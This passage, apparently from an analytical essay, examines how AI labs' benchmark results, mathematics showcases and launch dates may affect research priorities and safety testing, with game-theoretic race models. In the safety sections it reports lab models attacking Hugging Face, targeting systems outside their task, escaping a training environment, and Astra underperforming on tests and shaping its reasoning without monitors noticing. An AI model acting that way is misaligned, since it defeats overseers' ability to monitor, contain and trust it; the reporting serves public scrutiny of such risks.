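The leaderboard's operators disagreed with Singh and colleagues about the rest of the gain, which depends on whether the versions really differ. They said that the simulation greatly exaggerated the effect, and that any false advantage would fade as users voted on the released model. If one version is better than the others, a developer that picks it has simply made a better product. The operators added that any developer could submit versions for private testing, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. Both sides had an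 interest in the argument, since the operators ran the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which had models on it.

Even if the operators were right about the size of the effect, the leaderboard seems to have influenced what Meta built. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The released version came 32nd when the site tested it. This is unusually direct evidence that a showcase influenced development, although adjusting a chatbot's style is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

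### FrontierMath

Labs can also pay for the benchmarks they later try to do well on. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

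Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier and admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But outsiders couldn't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, and the first score had already shaped people's impressions of o3 at the launch.

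Epoch added a much harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, 14 months later, even Tier 4 was saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Epoch had already started on a replacement made of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key to leak. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark includes only problems whose proposed solutions a program can verify, so ease of checking affects which mathematics the models face. *About FrontierMath* (2026) adds that Epoch sorts the problems by significance, with advice from mathematicians, because some open problems matter far more than others. Epoch runs the tests itself and gives each model four tries at each problem.

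### Contests and famous problems

Mathematicians had also begun to set their own tests. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models attempt ten research-level questions. The mathematicians chose questions unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and the models solved more than half.

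OpenAI called its entry a "fast sprint" and said that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran the test themselves and published the AI systems' solutions with referees' reports. The ten problems had come up in the contributors' own research, so no lab could have picked them for publicity. But a question that matters to one working mathematician is unlikely to become major news.

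Most of the results that attracted attention were on problems that the labs, or people working with their models, had chosen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old question in algebra. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems.

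Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, pointed out that month that the most famous AI results were mostly counterexamples, though he added that the models could prove difficult statements too. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that a proof has to cover every case, while someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until one object works. If labs favour questions that a counterexample can settle, their successes will make their models look better at mathematics in general than they are.

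The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. He didn't say how many, so readers still couldn't work out how often Astra succeeded.

### The rumour that started the Navier–Stokes effort

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations. The question was one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were still open in the summer of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that the answer was no. Its proof describes a swirl of fluid that spirals inward and stretches, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean.

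OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to work on the problem. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had seen its performance improve sharply. They gave the model all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones.

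OpenAI used large groups of AI agents, copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages. Nearly 100 of them first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). The company then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the famous problems and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

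The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself, so it hurried to match a result its rival didn't have, before the rival had shown anything in public.

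Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had reached its proof independently. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two Euler proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises a wider question about whether researchers can safely use frontier labs' tools for unpublished discoveries.

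Competition also affected who was offered credit. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author, because he worked for a competitor. Willison believes OpenAI saw a chance to demonstrate the power of its latest model and didn't think hard about how this would look.

This is much better evidence than a pair of launch dates, because OpenAI itself gave the date, the change of plan and a slightly embarrassing reason for it. But the rumour explains only why the company turned to the Millennium problems that week. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes from that list because the Euler result suggested the problem could be solved. The company also needed to find out what its new model could do, and might have tried the same problems later without a rumour.

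### The mathematicians' objections

Mathematicians had already objected to how labs used their subject. On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which criticised companies for using mathematics as advertising and for treating success at particular problems as a measure of general reasoning. The group also feared that researchers would start to favour questions because machines could handle them, regardless of how important experts thought they were. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

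In September the 25 Fields medallists went further in their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that companies rushing to solve one problem after another were undermining the reasons for doing mathematics, which in their view go beyond collecting answers. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September, according to Hairer (2026) in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*.

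OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release many more results from its internal model.

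Hairer expected the labs to use whatever the group said as publicity. But he thought that refusing to talk would give OpenAI an easier victory, because it could then portray mathematicians as out of touch. He also considered it inconsistent to complain about how labs published their results and then refuse to advise them.

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first asks labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. It recommends that labs that continue to do so publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and avoid treating mathematical results as marketing. When releasing many results at once, they should also explain how they chose the problems and state how many of comparable difficulty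 the model had failed to solve.

### 722 manuscripts and about 4,000 problems

OpenAI published its further results a week later, on 6 October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, but it did not agree to stop testing. It argued that evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences would help it develop tools for those fields faster.

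TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

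This gives outsiders the number that most demonstrations leave out. If each family settles one problem, the model's success rate was

372 ÷ 4,000 = 0.093, or about 9 per cent.

But one family might answer several of the original questions, or several families might deal with parts of the same question. The rate is quite sensitive to how families and questions match up, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Problems solved | Share of 4,000 |
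|---|---|---|
| Two families for each problem | 186 | 5% |
| One family for each problem | 372 | 9% |
| Two families' worth of problems in each family | 744 | 19% |

These figures also treat every result as a complete solution, though some might be only partial progress.

Solving 9 per cent of open problems would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier. At that rate, a lab could also easily find a success to announce. If each problem independently had a 9.3 per cent chance of being solved, a lab that tried 25 would solve at least one about 91 per cent of the time. The average is also a poor guide to the hardest questions, which presumably have much lower success rates.

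The wide range of problems counts somewhat against the prestige explanation. A lab interested only in headlines would have little reason to try 4,000 questions, most of them little known outside a specialist field. But a very large release can impress readers with its size, even if few of them understand any of the results.

In a statement the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the main point of AGMAI's advice, rejected the claim that the release advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its complaint was about who decides what counts as progress in mathematics. It didn't point to an error in any proof, and a correct proof wouldn't resolve the complaint.

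### The Riemann hypothesis and after

TechSpot reports that the October release included advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems. One of the three problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who achieved OpenAI's result on it would receive an "instant Fields Medal".

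On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code but no formal paper. He said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, verified the proof within days.

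A stronger Navier–Stokes result also followed OpenAI's. The September proof settled the prize question as the Clay Institute had worded it, but it used a smooth outside force on the fluid, so a stronger theorem was still possible.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. Three rival labs had now announced mathematical results in 12 weeks. The timing suggests a contest, but it can't show whether either of the other two labs was responding to OpenAI. Alpöge had been using AI on famous problems long before OpenAI's September announcement, so he may have tried the Riemann hypothesis even without a rival's success.

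The Riemann result weakens one suspicion about how showcase problems are selected. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who says people could previously wonder whether AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so Anthropic can't be accused of picking an obscure question after seeing the answer.

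### Prestige and other reasons to choose mathematics

Labs would have good reasons to work on mathematics even if they never publicized the results. Alper and colleagues, who strongly object to the use of mathematics in advertising, also explain why it is attractive for training. Software can check a formal proof without human help, so a lab can generate a huge number of problems and train a model on feedback from its attempts. Developers also often assume that a model that improves at proofs will improve at other kinds of reasoning.

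The easy feedback from proof checkers explains labs' interest in mathematics better than their interest in the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can check a proof of an obscure lemma as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. For training, thousands of problems that a model sometimes solves are probably more useful than one that needs 10,000 agents. A lab that cared only about feedback that is easy to get would have little reason to spend so much on a Millennium problem.

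Famous problems are often important, though, which makes fame and importance hard to separate. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, cared deeply about several of the questions answered in OpenAI's August results and had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the topics (Yuen 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). Smithsonian Magazine quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who calls the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of human scientists. University mathematicians with no product to sell also choose famous problems, some of them partly for the prestige.

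A lab may also attempt harder problems because it has a new model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thought OpenAI had tried the August problems because Astra's scientific reasoning had improved so much. The company gave a similar reason in September, alongside the rumour. If this is right, labs attempt famous problems once they have some hope of solving them, and their rivals reach that point at about the same time because their models are similarly capable.

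OpenAI's spending roughly indicates how much it valued the Navier–Stokes result. The whole Millennium effort produced about 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price, went to Navier–Stokes. The internal model may have cost more or less to run than Astra, but the Navier–Stokes work clearly cost far more than three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Much of the difference reflects how hard the problem was. Still, OpenAI could have used the same money to try many less famous questions.

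Prestige therefore seems to have affected which problems OpenAI attempted first and how much it was willing to spend on them. The ability to check proofs is a better explanation of why labs work on mathematics at all. There is less evidence that publicity diverted resources from useful work that is harder to demonstrate. OpenAI has not said how it would otherwise have used the chips that week, and the agents it reassigned to Navier–Stokes had been working on other Millennium problems.

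## Whether safety work pays for launch dates

A demonstration could weaken safety work by leading a lab to test a model for less time, publish its system card late or not at all, move safety staff and chips to other work, or relax its own rules because a rival has released something similar. There is some evidence for each of these, mostly from 2024 and 2025 and mostly about OpenAI. But in 2026, labs also began delaying work for safety reasons.

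### GPT-4o's week of tests

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI held a live event to present GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. The tests took about a week. The paper's anonymous sources said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

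OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that a week had been enough to finish them, but that the schedule had been tight.

That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference. Its sources also said that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI said it had followed a careful process and rated the model medium risk, which was low enough for release under its rules.

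This is the best evidence that the date of a demonstration reduced the time for testing, because the sources gave both the date and a motive connected with a rival's event. But OpenAI has never published how long it had planned to test GPT-4o. The procedure was also new, and people often underestimate how long a new procedure will take, so the week might have been too short even if that was the original plan.

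### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The newspaper linked the change to competition.

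OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the paper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and said automation had made tests more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published new rules for dangerous capabilities four days after the article. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. OpenAI runs these tests on every frontier model before release. Experts examine a model more slowly if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, wants more evidence.

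Both accounts could be true. Testers can use automated tools to put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a day of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week did in 2023. But a laboratory study of whether a model helps people with dangerous biology is still limited by how long the experiments take, and a tester can't find in three days what earlier testers found only after two months of trying odd things.

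Bloomberg reported that Anthropic considered delaying Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after tests raised concerns that it might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic released the model on 24 February, five weeks after DeepSeek's R1 and one week after xAI's Grok 3. Its system card concluded that the model did not yet need the company's stronger protections, but that the next one might well need them. A late test result could evidently delay a launch at Anthropic. The episode would support the racing view only if Anthropic had cut its checks short to keep the launch date, and the release alone doesn't show that it did.

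### System cards that came after the launch

Labs have sometimes released a model weeks before explaining how they tested it.

| Model | Public release | System card or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

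These are some of the worst cases, and many other models came with a card on release day. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. When reporters asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company said the release was experimental, it had already tested the model for safety, and a card would follow when the model became generally available. The first card was short and gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, but they worked for its competitors.

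When a card is late, outsiders can't question the tests while the public is starting to use the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. OpenAI published o3's card on launch day, within a week of the report about its short tests, so a punctual card doesn't prove that a lab tested thoroughly either. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 now requires frontier developers to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new model, which leaves them less room for delay whatever a rival does.

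### Staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the week of the GPT-4o event. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received its promised share.

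Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that it was acceptable to delay a release if the model had not met the company's safety standard. Leike was not a neutral critic, since he joined Anthropic within weeks, but he had run the team he was describing. He complained about several years of priorities. GPT-4o may have been one of the "shiny products" he had in mind, but he did not say that its launch took chips from his team.

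*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle each subject. They disagree about whether a single team still looks at all the risks together.

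The change reportedly had more to do with streamlining the company before it sold shares than with any launch. OpenAI still identified a serious risk in Astra about a week later. When it then rebuilt its research systems to make them more secure, it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new ones, according to its account of the slowdown. During those weeks, at least, safety researchers got computing power before others.

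### Rules that depend on rivals

A lab can also decide in advance to let a competitor's behaviour affect its standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development.

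This rule covers a rival that develops or releases a dangerous system, although OpenAI's summary mentioned only release. A demonstration of an unreleased model could therefore prompt OpenAI to consider lowering its safeguards, but a demonstration alone would hardly count as rigorous confirmation.

The requirement to stay safer than the rival prevents an endless decline. Suppose lab A's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, lab B's rate 3, and both labs adopt OpenAI's rule. A may lower its safeguards to just above 3, but B can't lower its own at all, because A is still safer. The decline stops there, at a limit set by the less careful lab.

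OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this rule. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't attach the rule's conditions to that judgment. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes no exception for rivals in its rule on mitigation. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add protections before it deploys the model.

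Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The old policy committed it to stop training a sufficiently dangerous model unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, and that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

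Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of other labs and what it recommends for the whole industry. It has committed to following those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the two-lab game, this amounts to promising to test longer if the other lab does.

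*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they worked better and it could adopt them at a similar cost, so a rival can also raise standards under this policy. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was still rather negative.

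Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, too, whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which is harder to show once a rival has released a comparable model.

These provisions are good evidence that competition in general can weaken safety commitments, but not that demonstrations do, because they concern what a rival has built and how well the rival protects it. Under these rules, a rival that quietly released an unprotected model would matter more than one that gave a spectacular demonstration of a well-protected model.

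### What OpenAI paused for Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026, made up of several pauses, is the most detailed counterexample to the claim that labs put launches first.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Some code execution resumed fairly quickly; OpenAI reviewed other work case by case | The attack on Hugging Face |
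| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | To strengthen research systems and monitoring after the attack |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Tests suggesting Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | To set higher safety and security standards for training |

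The third pause followed a few days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its 7 August warning.

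Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of those 27 days were a delay, because the company had not announced a release date before the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. But Altman said in mid-August that a new model was still coming soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The longest pause was indeed in training for later versions. A lab would make that choice whether it wanted to protect its next launch or thought its largest, least understood training run was the most dangerous.

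OpenAI's tests suggest that the work before Astra's release improved the model. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave Sol's figure as 48 per cent on what seems to be the same kind of test. These are the company's own results, and some of the improvement came from research that began long before August.

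OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could better control the reasoning it wrote down, and when researchers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI did not delay the launch over this, noting that these failures came mainly from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still saying that it would revise them.

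OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. Yicai reported that the company's revenue grew 18 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, reaching $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Some investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, according to the same article. Stopping work probably hurt OpenAI commercially, which makes the safety explanation more believable. Sceptics quoted in the article suspected that a lab could use safety to explain a training run that was going badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

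The warning also helped to advertise Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. After a month of caution, OpenAI still competed for rank when it launched the model. It presented Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), it also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

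Later pauses make it harder to dismiss the August pause as a one-off publicity exercise. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so it slowed down without a firm commitment to do so. OpenAI, by contrast, may have slowed down because its written framework required extra safeguards during Astra's development.

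### Two indexes that point in different directions

The Future of Life Institute graded the leading companies' safety practices in December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ to C and then C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C− and then C, and Anthropic's from C to C+, where it stayed. These small improvements came as flagship releases by the seven labs in Segreto's count doubled between 2024 and 2025. If faster launches were steadily eroding safety work, a consistent outside measure should have shown the labs getting worse.

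By contrast, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index measures how much companies disclose about their models. Both indexes changed their criteria between editions, and the transparency index also changed which companies it covered. A lab can also improve its grade by publishing a better policy even if its staff have fewer days to test each model, so neither index shows whether labs cut safety work to launch sooner.

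### Separating the date from the competition

Most of this evidence concerns product launches, which combine a public demonstration with a release. A lab can also demonstrate a model without releasing it, as OpenAI did when an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That model didn't need to pass the tests for public use, but a powerful internal model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

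The dates in OpenAI's two accounts suggest that the mathematics model came from the large training run it had paused for safety. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, the same day it said it began training the new model, and heard the rumour about the Millennium problems four days later. It says it now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company uses them. If OpenAI published the date the mathematics model passed, outsiders could see whether the rumour had shortened the check. Without that date, the quick start raises the question but isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped anything.

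For launches, the most useful record would be how many days a lab planned to test each model and how many days it actually tested it. Researchers could then compare launches with and without a public launch date, and with and without a rival's demonstration during testing. The invented figures below are the average testing days lost.

| | No rival demonstration during testing | Rival demonstration during testing |
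|---|---|---|
| No public launch date | 1 | 4 |
| Public launch date | 6 | 12 |

In this example, a public date alone adds five days to the loss (6 − 1), and a rival's demonstration alone adds three (4 − 1). A launch with both loses 12 days, more than the nine (1 + 5 + 3) it would lose if the two effects simply added up. A rival's demonstration therefore does more harm when the lab has already committed to a date. General competition could explain why every lab tests quickly, but it wouldn't by itself produce this pattern.

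Real records would be harder to interpret. A lab that expects to be rushed might plan only a week of tests and complete them all, so its records would show no lost time. Researchers would need the plans for several generations of models, going back to when testers had months. They would also need to know which version of the model the testers had, how many people worked on the tests, and how much computing power the automated tests used, because a day of testing can involve very different amounts of work.

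Outsiders may soon be better able to collect such records. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover talking to employees and publishing findings, so assessors could ask the people who ran the tests whether a launch date had affected the testing.

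Anthropic already publishes planned and actual dates for some safety projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company aimed to build a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. To do the same for model testing, a lab would have to record its planned start and end dates before testing began, then publish them beside the actual dates in the system card.

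## Whether showing less, or showing it differently, would slow the race

If demonstrations sometimes make rivals hurry, labs could show less, or let someone else choose what to show. Whether that would help depends on how a lab reacts to learning how close its rivals are. In game theorists' models of simple races, hiding capabilities lowers the risk under some conditions and raises it under others.

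### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

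A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's win. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, because it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore prefers to undercut the leader when

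*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it stays at *s* = *d*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

Suppose *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. If the leader stays at 0.4, the rival gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or holds back, so it has no reason to undercut.

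A demonstration can change the outcome by changing what the teams believe about the gap. If both think the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the rival then demonstrates that the gap is only 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60 per cent. But if the leader demonstrates that the gap is 0.5 or more, it can take every precaution, because the rival no longer gains by trying to catch up.

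### Hidden and known capabilities

Teams don't know in advance which kind of news a demonstration will bring, so Armstrong and colleagues average over many possible gaps in capability. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Safety lowers a team's score by at most one point, so when *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

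| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but labs can't choose it because each already knows a good deal about its own models. They can choose only between the last two columns, and a truthful demonstration moves them towards the last one. That move makes the race safer when both enmity and *µ* are low, and about twice as dangerous in both rows where *µ* is 3.

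Teams take risks in different situations when capabilities are hidden than when they are known. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low. It can then win only if its rival's capability is low too, which rarely happens when *µ* is large. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the rival is close behind, which can happen as easily between two strong teams as between two weak ones.

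In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They wrote about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave a state with score *k*<sub>1</sub> the following chance of beating one with score *k*<sub>2</sub>:

exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ [exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)]

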